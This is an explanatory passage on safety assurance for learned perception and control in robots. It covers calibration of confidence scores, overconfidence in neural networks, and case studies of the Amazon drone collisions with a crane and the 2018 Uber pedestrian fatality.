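# Failure and safety assurance of learned perception and control in physical robots

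## How learned robots sense and act, and what counts as a failure

A robot senses its surroundings and moves in response. For most of the history of robotics, engineers wrote the rules connecting sensing to movement by hand. Increasingly, they train neural networks to replace part or all of those rules. A neural network is a mathematical function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training means tuning the parameters on recorded or simulated data until the outputs are right often enough. Any part of a robot's software that gets its behaviour this way is a *learned component*.

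In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025) write that a mistake by a learned perception component can be catastrophic in machines such as driverless cars, surgical robots and drones flying over cities. For some jobs, such as finding pedestrians in a camera image, they see no other method that works. Waymo's driverless cars had already covered more than 200 million fully autonomous miles by August 2026, according to the company's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026).

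*Safety assurance* means showing with evidence that a machine will not hurt people more often than is acceptable for its use. This is easier for conventional parts than for learned ones, because a conventional part's behavior often reveals that it is broken, while a neural network can return a wrong answer in the same format and at the same speed as a right one.

### One decision, from sensor to brake

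Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists the usual stages in the car's response: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

A robot's sensors produce raw measurements, with no labels for objects such as people. Cameras record colour and texture, lidar measures distance with laser light and returns a three-dimensional cloud of points, and radar measures how fast things are moving, even in bad weather.

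In the perception stage, a learned detector converts the pixels and points into objects. For the pedestrian, it typically outputs a box around her position and a class name, usually with a score between 0 and 1. Later stages work from the box. Kapse objects that a box and a name leave out context that would help the decision, such as whether she is looking at her phone.

Prediction estimates where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds. It often produces several candidates, such as her continuing across the road or stepping back. Planning then chooses a path and a speed for the car. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes one common format for the result, a list of positions (x, y), called waypoints, that the car should reach at set times. Control turns the waypoints into a steering angle, a throttle setting and a brake command.

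When the car slows, the next camera image shows the pedestrian nearer, from a slightly different angle, and perhaps reacting to the car. Engineers call this a *closed loop* because each action changes what the robot senses next. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) organises its survey of robot learning around this loop. It also notes that the world keeps moving while the computer works, so an action that suited the scene when the robot sensed it can be out of date by the time the motors carry it out. If the loop runs ten times a second, the car in the example travels 1.4 metres on every pass.

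A robot's *policy* is the function that turns what it senses into its next action. The five stages together form one policy, but there are other ways to build one.

### Three designs

A *modular* design has a separate program for each stage. Its main advantage is that engineers can inspect what passes between the stages. If the car fails to brake, they can check the logs to see whether the detector produced a box for the pedestrian and, if it did, where the system predicted she would be. The main weakness is that an error in one stage can cause errors in later ones. In Kapse's example, a misread traffic light leads to a bad path and possibly a collision. *Continuous Actions from Discrete Minds* (2026) lists this accumulation of errors among the main drawbacks of modular designs. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that engineers tune each module against its own measure,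 which may have little to do with driving. A detector that finds a high share of all pedestrians in a test set can still be poor at finding those in the car's path.

An *end-to-end* design replaces the chain with one network that runs from sensor data to steering. An early example is ALVINN, a road-following system from 1989. It passed a camera image of 30 by 32 units and a laser range image of 8 by 32 through 29 hidden units, and produced a turn curvature on 46 output units. By Kapse's account, it could follow roads both in simulation and in real conditions. The main objection to the design is still that it has no internal list of objects. Without statements such as "there is a pedestrian 30 metres ahead", which can be true or false, an engineer sees only a steering angle and cannot tell what the network missed. The term has since broadened, and *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*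 applies it to systems that may keep intermediate outputs, as long as all the parts are trained to serve the final driving behaviour.

A *vision-language-action model* is a large network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot motions. Hu and colleagues write it as

a = H(F(x))

where x is everything the robot receives at a given moment (images, the instruction, its own speed), F is a vision-language model that relates pictures to text, and H is an action head that turns F's internal result into motion. *SentryVLA* (2026) gives RT-2, OpenVLA and π0 as examples for robot arms, all of which combine training on images and text with demonstrations by robots. These networks are enormous beside ALVINN. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) describes one, LingBot-VLA 2.0, with four billion parameters in its backbone. It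 returns fifty actions at a time, of which the robot executes ten, so by the tenth action the image behind the motion is nine steps old.

Hu and colleagues expect such models to be easier to interpret than a plain camera-to-steering network, because they can connect actions to language. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) gives reason for caution. It examined robot policies that kept going for the original target after the experimenters had changed the instruction. The new wording changed the networks' predicted actions, so language did affect them, but it did not determine where the arm went.

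Working systems mix modular and end-to-end designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an encoder that fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and richer internal signals, a vision-language model for rare and unusual scenes such as a burning vehicle ahead, and a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. A separate onboard layer then checks each trajectory. In its August 2026 post, the company rejects both extremes. It calls a mass of small modules unmaintainable at scale and warns of "black box failures" in pure end-to-end networks. This is a company's account of its own product, but it suggests that a builder need not choose one design outright.

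All three designs draw on the same few training methods. In *supervised learning*, the network receives inputs paired with correct answers, such as images in which people have outlined every pedestrian, and training adjusts the parameters to bring the network's outputs closer to those answers. *Imitation learning* does the same, using the recorded actions of a human driver or operator as the correct answers. In *reinforcement learning*, the policy acts, often in simulation, and training adjusts it towards actions that earn more reward, such as reward for making progress without a collision.

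None of these methods involves writing down what the component must do in each situation. Ferreira and colleagues put the lack of a well-defined specification first among the new problems that machine learning brings to safety work. Without such a specification, it is harder to define a mistake.

### Error, failure, hazard and harm

The standard vocabulary comes from computer engineering. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), define a *failure* as an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the cause of an error. The terms are relative to where one draws the boundary, since every component is a system in its own right: a missed pedestrian is a failure of the detector and an error inside the car.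 For robots it is clearest to fix the levels:

- A **component error** is an output that is wrong about the world, or an action that is wrong for the situation, whether or not anything comes of it.
- A **system failure** is an event in which the robot as a whole does not do what it should, such as driving on when it ought to brake.
- A **hazard** is a potential source of harm, such as a car moving at speed towards a crossing that its software has recorded as empty.
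- **Harm** is injury to people or, in the broader usage, damage to property or surroundings as well.

The definition of component error refers to the world rather than to a specification because a learned detector's specification, if it has one, is likely to be statistical. It might require the detector to find 99.9% of pedestrians under certain conditions. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a thousand meets that specification, but each miss is still an error that matters to the person missed.

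Many errors never become failures, as Avižienis and colleagues stress. For example, the detector may lose the pedestrian for a single frame when the car is already braking. The tracking software carries her last position forward until the detector finds her again a tenth of a second later, and the car keeps braking throughout. A checking layer like Waymo's can also prevent a failure by rejecting a bad trajectory before the car follows it. A network's error rate alone is therefore a poor measure of how dangerous the machine that contains it is.

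The converse case is less intuitive. Harm can occur with every component inside its specification. Suppose a manufacturer specifies a detector that finds pedestrians out to 30 metres, software that applies the brakes within half a second, and brakes that slow the car at 7 m/s² on dry asphalt. The stopping distance is

d = vt + v²/2a

where v is the speed, t the delay and a the deceleration. At 50 km/h the car rolls 6.9 metres before the brakes act and needs another 13.8 to stop. That makes 20.7 metres, with nine to spare. On packed snow the tyres might allow only 3 m/s². The total becomes 39.1 metres, and the car reaches a pedestrian whom it detected at 30 metres while still doing about 27 km/h. The detector, the software and the brakes have all performed as specified. Whoever combined them did not allow for snow.

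According to Avižienis and colleagues, a service can fail because it departs from its specification or because the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. The car industry addresses these two kinds of problem in separate International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctioning electronics. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that are free of such faults but behave hazardously because of gaps in the specification or limits in performance. It includes the inability to perceive the environment correctly as an example and specifically identifies machine learning as an area where these causes are relevant. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) concludes more generally that safety is a property of the whole deployed system, because components that are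 each reliable or even verified can form an unsafe machine when their assumptions are incompatible.

### The operational design domain

The manufacturer can fix the problem in the snow example by forbidding driving on snow or by capping the speed there at 12 metres per second (43 km/h), at which the formula gives a stopping distance of exactly 30 metres, with no margin. Either restriction sets the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as places, weather, speeds and tasks.

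Safety claims about robots usually hold only within the robot's defined domain. New UN rules require automated driving systems to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, according to UN News (2026). AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary by a vehicle-security company, adds that this requirement applies within the vehicle's defined domain. Narrowing the domain is therefore a legitimate safety measure, and two robots with the same failure rate may have achieved it under very different conditions.

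A learned component can still be wrong inside its domain, however. People describe the domain in terms like "dry roads, daylight, up to 50 km/h", but the network works on pixel values, and no list of conditions covers every combination of pixel values. For this reason, Ferreira and colleagues consider it impossible to validate a complete domain. One of their examples is a pedestrian detector trained in summer and then used on people in winter clothes. A dry, bright street in January may be well inside the domain and still present a *distribution shift*, a difference between the conditions a component was trained on and those it now operates in. Errors also occur without a shift. The best image classifier in their survey was close to 91% accurate on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with test pictures assumed to come from the same distribution as the training pictures.

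### Confidently wrong

A component is *confidently wrong* when it makes an error and gives the rest of the system no usable sign that it may be wrong. For example, a detector might report an occupied crossing as empty with a score of 0.98. A network that outputs a bad steering angle without a score also qualifies, because the definition depends on what information the other parts of the robot receive.

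Software crashes, sensor faults and network errors are different kinds of failure. When the detector's program crashes, its messages stop, and a simple timer that expects one every tenth of a second can trigger a fallback. A broken sensor produces dead pixels, displaced pixels or noise, for which Ferreira and colleagues point to dedicated detection methods and backup sensors. A noisy image may also cause a network that is working properly to make a confident error. Because the fault lies in the sensor, a check on the sensor may catch it. A sensor check won't help when the network misreads a clean image of an overturned truck.

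Declared uncertainty is the third case to distinguish. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) describes a robot whose policy proposes K possible actions. A vision-language model picks the one that fits the instruction or returns option K+1, "none of the above". If it returns "none of the above", the robot can ask its user a question or request retraining. At that point the robot has not done the task, but it has not acted on a wrong answer either.

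To be usable, a confidence score must be *calibrated*, meaning that stated confidence matches the actual share of correct outputs. OpenVLA already produces probabilities for its actions, but *CalVLA* (2026) notes that such probabilities may not predict whether the task will succeed, and that imitating demonstrations does not explicitly teach a model whether its own behaviour will work. The score must also arrive in time, and the robot needs a safe way to respond to it. Stopping is not always safe, and *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* gives the examples of a robot that is balancing or bearing a load.

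Whether confidently wrong components make a robot too dangerous to use depends on three things. The first is how their errors arise and reach the physical world, including through *compounding error*, in which small mistakes in action lead the robot into increasingly unfamiliar states. The second is how much error a particular use can tolerate, which is less for surgery on a patient than for a simulation that can be restarted. The third is how often robots in service fail, per mile, per operation or per object picked. A *safety case*, the structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, has to cover all three.

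## Confidence and correctness in robot perception

A low confidence score is the most common sign that a learned component may be wrong. Planning software can brake at once for a pedestrian scored 0.95 and wait for another frame when the score is 0.4. This approach makes sense only if the scores reflect how often the detector is right.

### Where the score comes from

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw number per class, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁ to z_K into positive numbers that add up to 1:

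p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The class with the largest p_k is the network's answer, and that p_k is its confidence. Suppose an image patch gets logits of 4 for pedestrian, 1 for cyclist and 0 for road sign. Softmax turns them into 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Many object detectors instead pass each logit separately through the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + exp(−z)), which turns a logit of 4.6 into a detection score of 0.99.

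Neither formula measures whether the answer is correct, although these numbers look like probabilities. If training had produced logits twice as large (8, 2 and 0), the answer would still be "pedestrian", but the confidence would be 0.997. Softmax also divides its total among only the listed classes, so a network whose classes are pedestrian, cyclist and road sign has to label a deer as one of the three.

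Vision-language-action models also produce scores, but theirs apply to robot movements. OpenVLA describes each movement of a robot arm with seven tokens, one per dimension of the motion, and computes a softmax over the possible values of each. In *Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Zollo and Zemel (2025) average the probabilities of the seven chosen values and use the result as an estimate of the probability that the whole task will succeed. They call this average a proxy and test how well it predicts success, because imitation training does not use task outcomes.

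### Calibration and how to measure it

A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = p) = p

Of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. Nobody can check this for every p with a finite number of predictions, so engineers sort the predictions into bins by confidence and compare averages. The standard summary is the *expected calibration error* (ECE), which Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write as

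ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

where B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, n is the total number of predictions, acc is the share of a bin that is correct and conf is the bin's average confidence. They also give the *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any one bin, for uses where the worst case matters.

Suppose a car's detector makes 1,000 detections, scores each 0.99, and gets ten wrong. The detections all fall into one bin, where accuracy and confidence are both 0.99, so both measures of calibration error are zero. If 20 of the detections were made in fog and all ten errors are among them, then half the detections in fog are wrong despite their 0.99 scores. Calibration is still perfect because it is measured over the whole collection, where scores that are slightly too low for the 980 clear-weather detections offset scores that are much too high for the 20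 in fog.

Splitting the data by weather does not reveal the problem if the gaps are then averaged. The gap is 0.49 in fog and 0.01 in clear air, but the average weighted by the number of detections is (20 × 0.49 + 980 × 0.01)/1,000, or just under 0.02. To find the problem, an engineer has to examine fog separately, which requires identifying it as a relevant condition beforehand.

The usual measure for object detectors is the detection calibration error, which compares confidence with precision (the share of reported objects that match a real one) instead of accuracy. In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) measured this error for two detectors, one using six cameras and the other lidar, both trained on nuScenes, a public set of urban driving recordings. Averaged over object classes and twelve score thresholds, confidence and precision differed by 8.6 percentage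 points for the camera detector and 15.5 for the lidar detector.

A stricter version gives a detection less credit the further its box lies from the object, and none beyond two metres. On that measure the camera detector's error rises to 27.2 points and the lidar detector's only to 17.4, which fits with lidar measuring distance directly. When a car has to stop before reaching a pedestrian, a two-metre error in position can matter as much as a wrong class name, and a high class score is weak evidence that the position is accurate.

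### Why networks are overconfident

Overconfidence comes partly from training. The usual loss for a classifier is −ln p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. This loss is lowest on average when the outputs equal the true probabilities, a standard result that Guo and colleagues cite. However, a large network can learn to classify nearly every training image correctly, and after that only higher confidence can reduce the loss. Raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts an image's loss from 0.105 to 0.010. The extra confidence does no harm on the training images, where the answers are right, but it carries over to new images, where some are wrong.

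Guo and colleagues saw this in a 110-layer network trained on small photographs in 100 classes. Late in training, its loss on test images got worse while its error rate fell from 29% to 27%. They also found that a five-layer network designed in 1998 was well calibrated and that calibration worsened as networks grew. The link between size and poor calibration has not held up as a general rule. According to Zollo and Zemel, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found that more accurate networks are generally better calibrated.

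A second mechanism concerns inputs unlike anything in the training data. Most image networks are built from ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove that such a network becomes arbitrarily confident along almost any direction away from the origin. The proof has three steps:

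1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input.
2. If one takes an input x and scales it up to αx, the point eventually enters a region that it never leaves, however large α becomes.
3. From there on, each logit grows or falls linearly with α. Unless two classes have exactly the same slopes, one pulls ahead without limit, and softmax sends its probability towards 1.

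For example, if one of two classes has a logit lead that grows by 0.1 for each unit of α, its confidence rises from 0.73 at α = 10 to 0.99995 at α = 100, even though the input has not become more like that class.

Hein and colleagues say that their theorem does not directly apply to images, because pixel values are bounded and an image cannot move infinitely far from the training data. For a robot's camera, the theorem explains a tendency toward overconfidence but does not guarantee it. They also show that overconfidence far from the data is avoidable. Radial basis function networks, an older design, give nearly equal probabilities to all classes there, and training a ReLU network to give low confidence on noise images also lowers its confidence on some unrelated photographs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023)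 adds an extra output class that comes to dominate the original ones as the input moves away from the data.

Robots encounter milder forms of unfamiliarity far more often. Under distribution shift, the network's parameters stay the same while the relation between pixels and objects changes, so accuracy can fall without a matching fall in confidence. Beemelmanns and colleagues tested their two detectors on the same driving scenes after applying ten kinds of artificial corruption at three levels of severity. The calibration error rose from 8.6 to 13.0 points for the camera detector and from 15.5 to 22.5 for the lidar detector. Artificial corruption only approximates real weather, but it leaves the objects in the scene unchanged, so the change in error comes from the sensor data alone.

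### Objects that never get a score

All of this applies only to objects that the detector reports. A pedestrian it misses has no box, class or score, so the planning software receives the same empty list as it would for an empty road.

A detector can miss a pedestrian in two ways. The detectors in *Query2Uncertainty* consider 900 candidate objects per scene, and the software drops every candidate that scores below a chosen threshold. If the pedestrian's candidate scores 0.04 and the threshold is 0.05, the software discards some evidence of her that the network had found. A lower threshold would keep her candidate, but it would also admit false alarms that make the car brake unnecessarily. In the second case, none of the 900 candidates corresponds to her, so changing the threshold doesn't help.

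Calibration measures do not capture either. Suppose 100 pedestrians cross the road and the detector reports 80 objects at a score of 0.95, of which 76 are real pedestrians. Precision is 0.95 and the calibration error is zero, but the detector has missed 24 people. Correcting the scores does not recover missed objects. The best standard correction that Beemelmanns and colleagues tried cut the camera detector's calibration error from 8.6 points to 3.0, but the detector's mean average precision, a measure of detection quality that falls when objects are missed, only went from 38.25% to 38.26%.

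Some networks classify every point in the scene instead of listing objects. When such a network misses a pedestrian, it still gives the points on her body a confidence score, but for a wrong label such as "road" or "vegetation". The score is useful only if it drops where the label is wrong. *Invascal* (2026) tested a standard network of this kind on lidar scans and found it clearly overconfident, with few points at low confidence. Changing the training objective generally reduced average miscalibration but did not necessarily make calibration even across confidence levels.

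### Noise, ignorance and two repairs

A score of 0.5 can have two different causes. A pedestrian 150 metres away may cover so few pixels that nobody could tell her from a post. This uncertainty comes from noise in the data and is called *aleatoric*; more training would not reduce it. An overturned truck may fill half the image and still get a score of 0.5 because no training image showed one. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what the model has learned, and more examples would reduce it. A single softmax output does not separate the two. Epistemic uncertainty is more dangerous because the network may just as easily give an unfamiliar object a score of 0.99.

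One way to detect what a network hasn't learned is to train several networks on the same data from different random starting points and compare their answers. The members of this *ensemble* tend to agree when the training data determines the answer and may differ when it doesn't, so the robot can treat disagreement as a warning. But they can all be wrong in the same way, because they share training data and its gaps.

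Ensembles did not help in *Query2Uncertainty*. An ensemble of six networks had a calibration error of 9.1 points for the camera and 16.0 for lidar, slightly worse than a single network, and mean average precision for the camera fell from 38% to 33%. Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute this to the merging of the six sets of boxes, which is hard when small objects such as traffic cones stand close together. The result therefore counts against ensembles of box detectors in crowded scenes more than against ensembles in general.

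Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, estimate uncertainty in robot-arm control with less computation. They make small random changes to one network's weights and measure how far the proposed movements diverge. They argue that sampling several movements from an unchanged network mostly captures variation in how that network generates actions. They compare the two methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On a simulated benchmark with shifted conditions, their method had the highest average AUROC of those compared and consistently beat sampling. On a real robot with an unfamiliar object, they claim only that it was competitive.

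*Temperature scaling* addresses a different problem, scores that are too high or too low overall. It divides every logit by one number T before the softmax, and engineers choose T so that the scores fit a held-out set of labelled data. With T = 2, the score for the pedestrian in the first example drops from 0.94 to 0.74. The largest logit remains the largest, so every answer stays the same, including the wrong ones. The same T also applies in fog and sunshine, so if all 1,000 detections in the earlier example have the same logit, they all get the same new score. Hein and colleagues add that temperature scaling does not stop confidence from rising far from the training data, because dividing by T only slows the growth of the gap between the logits.

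More flexible corrections exist. Isotonic regression replaces each score using a step function that never decreases, and engineers can fit a separate function for each object class. Beemelmanns and colleagues also built versions that lower a detection's confidence when the network's internal description of the object looks unlike those from training. Their results, as calibration error in percentage points, were:

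| Correction | Camera, normal | Camera, corrupted | Lidar, normal | Lidar, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 13.0 | 15.5 | 22.5 |
| Temperature scaling, one T for all classes | 7.9 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 15.8 |
| Isotonic regression, class by class | 3.0 | 7.4 | 1.9 | 7.1 |
| The same, adjusted for unfamiliar objects | 3.0 | 7.2 | 1.8 | 6.9 |

They conclude that under corruption the standard corrections perform about the same as no correction. Their figures support this for the camera detector corrected with a single temperature T, but class-by-class isotonic regression kept much of its benefit on both sensors. It still left errors two to four times as large as under normal conditions. The paper's main proposal, an adjustment for unfamiliar objects, improved on isotonic regression by only about 0.2 points.

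### Measurements on robot arms

Zollo and Zemel made one of the broadest measurements of calibration in vision-language-action models. They ran four model families, plus compressed versions of one, on sets of household-like tasks in the LIBERO simulator, with 500 trials for each of 22 combinations of model and task set. Using the confidence score before the first movement, they found calibration errors from 0.046 to 0.381. The largest error was OpenVLA's on LIBERO-10, which includes tasks such as putting two groceries in a basket. OpenVLA succeeded in 53% of its trials on that set.

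In the six combinations followed most closely through time, the scores became more reliable up to about the middle of the task, then stopped improving or got worse. The late decline occurs because a score reflects how predictable the next movement is, rather than how likely the task is to succeed. Once the arm has knocked over a bottle that it cannot set upright, the chance of success is close to zero, but the next movement may still be easy to predict and so get a high score.

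How a system combines confidence scores across steps also matters. Suppose a robot arm takes 200 steps, 195 of them at a confidence of 0.95 and five, during the grasp, at 0.3. The average is still 0.93. *Shifting Uncertainty to Critical Moments* (2026) criticises whole-task averages because they can hide short, local uncertainty.

Zollo and Zemel also used a language model to rephrase each instruction in 20 ways, then averaged the robot model's confidence over the versions. The calibration error fell in five of six settings, including from 0.088 to 0.053 for OpenVLA on one task set. Averaging reduces the effect of wording but doesn't address gaps in what the robot model has learned, because all 20 versions go through the same network. It can also be slow. In *VLAConf*, Huang, Gu and colleagues (2026) timed a method of this kind at 713 milliseconds per query, compared with 65 for using the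 model's own probabilities directly. Zollo and Zemel expect that running the versions in parallel would add little delay.

Even a well-calibrated confidence score may not distinguish failed attempts from successful ones. On 100 held-out LIBERO-10 trials, *CalVLA* found that OpenVLA's own confidence had an AUROC of 0.45, so it ranked failures no better than chance. Retraining the model on pairs of successful and failed attempts raised the AUROC to 0.74, averaged over three training runs. The average success rate fell from 58% to 55% because retraining changed the controller as well as its scores. A simple linear detector that left the controller unchanged reached an AUROC of 0.64. The results cover one model on one simulated benchmark, and the test was too small to establish that 0.74 is better than 0.64.

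Measurements on physical robots are scarcer. Huang and colleagues ran a real arm 151 times on three tasks, with a separate confidence estimator that uses the model's internal signals. The calibration error averaged 0.104 and was highest, at 0.158, for folding a towel, which the arm did successfully in 24 of 48 attempts. About 50 runs per task is very few for measuring calibration. Ten confidence bins would hold about five runs each, and chance alone can then produce gaps of that size between confidence and success rate.

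### Is a well-calibrated robot a safe robot?

Each step of the short argument that makes this claim attractive can fail on its own. The argument is that testing shows the scores are calibrated, that they will therefore be calibrated in use, that errors will then show up as low scores, that the robot will respond to a low score by doing something safe, and that the remaining errors will be rare enough to accept.

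Calibration achieved in testing carries over only partly to new conditions. Beemelmanns and colleagues trained and calibrated a camera detector on scenes from Boston and tested it in Singapore. The calibration error there was 10.1 points without correction and 5.1 with the best standard correction. Their adjustment for unfamiliar objects reduced the error to 3.6, and it worked better here than on corrupted images. Huang and colleagues report errors of only 0.02 to 0.04 under shifted conditions in simulation, but they first recalibrated on each shifted task set. A robot that meets fog for the first time can't do this because it has no labelled fog data.

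Calibration also does not guarantee that errors get low scores. Huang and colleagues included a predictor that, by design, gives every attempt the same confidence, the average success rate in the calibration data. Its calibration error of 0.017 was the lowest in the comparison, so choosing by calibration error alone would select it. But it cannot distinguish failures from successes, so its AUROC was exactly 0.5. Their own estimator had a higher calibration error, 0.062, but an AUROC of 0.876.

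Some dangerous errors, such as missed objects, have no relevant confidence score. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) describes another kind. A warehouse robot moving at 1.2 m/s needs 0.95 metres to stop, including a small margin, but a hidden pallet has cut its reliable clearance to 0.8 metres. Because the map is out of date, the planner proposes a shortcut through the aisle. The proposal fits the instruction and may well score highly, since the score doesn't take the map's age into account. The example is hypothetical, and Or is the founder of a company, STATE16, but the arithmetic is correct.

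A robot also needs a safe response available when its risk score is high. In simulation, Huang and colleagues let an expert policy take over briefly in the 10% of attempts with the highest risk scores, and success rose from 88.7% to 94.7%. When the expert helped in a random 9% of attempts, success was 89.7%. This is good evidence that a score that distinguishes likely failures from likely successes is useful in practice. However, they selected the high-risk attempts from complete recordings, which a robot doesn't have in the middle of a task, and the expert was always available. A car travelling at 50 km/h may have no expert to take over and too little time to respond. Runtime monitors and conformal prediction, a statistical method for setting alarm thresholds, are meant to make such responses dependable.

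Finally, calibration does not limit how often a robot errs. A detector that runs ten times a second with 99% confidence and 99% accuracy is well calibrated, but it still produces a wrong output every ten seconds on average. Tracking software can bridge most of these errors if they occur singly, but not if they occur in a row, as in fog.

A model with better-calibrated confidence can still fail more often. In Zollo and Zemel's data, OpenVLA had a calibration error of 0.088 and UniVLA had one of 0.162 on the same 500 simulated trials, but OpenVLA failed 86 times and UniVLA failed 14 times. Because UniVLA failed so rarely, most of its calibration error must come from confidence scores that were too low. A robot that used those scores to decide when to ask for help would ask more often than it needed to.

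## How a misread scene leads to an accident

Whether a perception error causes harm depends on how the rest of the robot responds to it. Cars and drones record much of what their software computes, so investigators can often trace an error from sensing to movement and find the first step that failed. That failure can be any of five kinds: the robot misses an object, misclassifies it, mispredicts its motion, misjudges its own state (such as its height, its position or where something has hit it), or reads the scene correctly but responds wrongly.

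Many accidents involve more than one of these. It is hard to find out whether the part at fault was a learned component, because investigators usually describe what a part did and not how engineers built it.

### Missed objects

On the morning of 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones flew into the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. Both were MK30s, which take off, fly and land without a pilot. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, examined the collisions. NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025), an entry in an independent index of the agency's records, describes the sequence of events.

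Amazon's ground crews scan the area for obstructions twice a day, in the morning and around midday. On the day two of the company's drones hit a crane, the crews scanned at about 6:58 and found nothing. A construction crew put up the crane between 7:30 and 8:00. The first drone hit it at 9:49, and the crane's operator stopped work to look at the damage. The second drone left Amazon's depot at 9:56 and hit the crane at about 9:58. The collisions injured nobody, but a battery fire followed.

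The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the operator put the top of the crane at 197 feet, so a drone on its planned path would have cleared the crane by about three feet. But he estimated that the drones struck at 150 to 165 feet. Either some of these figures are wrong or the drones were lower than planned.

The NTSB's account does not state what the drones' sensors had detected. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, Amazon designed the MK30 to stop its flight and land when it encounters an unexpected obstacle. Two collisions with no such landing suggest that neither drone detected the crane in time, but a drone that detected it and reacted too late would also have crashed. It is not known whether a learned component was at fault. The procedure had a clearer weakness, since a scan at 6:58 cannot detect a crane that goes up at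 7:30. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, which represents private pilots, argued that two crashes into one obstacle within minutes indicated a systemic problem. That seems right, because the second drone was the same model flying the same kind of mission, and nothing had changed since the first one crashed.

### A label that kept changing

The best-documented misclassification killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across a road at night, away from any crosswalk, when a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own experimental driving system hit her at 39 mph. The road was dry and lit, and the car's speed was within Uber's 45 mph limit for testing. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* lists what the software made of her after that:

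| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other (unknown object) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Changes several times between vehicle and other | Changes between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
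| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a "goal" based on its class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, had the goal of driving along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the software stopped using the earlier positions. An object newly classed as unknown had neither a history nor a goal, so the software treated it as standing still. When an object stayed classed as a vehicle or bicycle long enough to build up a history, its goal led the software to predict a path along the lane. The woman was walking across the lanes the whole time, which none of these predictions allowed for.

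The software could have used the woman's measured speed to predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk, but only if it had continuously classified her as a pedestrian, and it never classified her as one. According to the NTSB, the design did not account for jaywalking.

The software did not place her in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when the car was doing 43 mph (19.2 m/s) and had about 22 metres left. The system could brake at no more than 7 m/s², so the car needed 26 metres to stop (v²/2a) even if full braking began at once. Full braking would have taken 1.4 seconds to build up, because a second limit allowed the deceleration to grow by only 5 m/s² each second.

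Uber had also programmed the system to delay braking for one second after detecting an emergency, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The human operator was supposed to step in, but the system did not alert her when the delay began. The delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when a collision was already unavoidable. In that situation, the system was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, not to brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. Volvo's own automatic emergency braking was off because Uber's system disabled it in autonomous mode.

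The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It lists Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. The software still played a role. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe, but Uber had put an operator in the car because it expected its software to fail sometimes.

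Neither document says whether Uber trained the classifier on data, though such classifiers usually are. The rules that discarded her movement and delayed braking were design choices, and Uber changed both after the crash. Uber also reran the sensor data through newer software, which it said classified her correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and began braking more than four seconds before it. Because Uber was testing its own fix on a crash it already knew about, the result is better evidence of what went wrong in Tempe than of how the new software would perform elsewhere.

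The classifier's label changed several times in about a second, so it was not, strictly speaking, confidently wrong. These changes were a usable sign that the classifier might be wrong, but the path predictor discarded the evidence that would have helped most each time the label changed.

### Motion predicted wrongly

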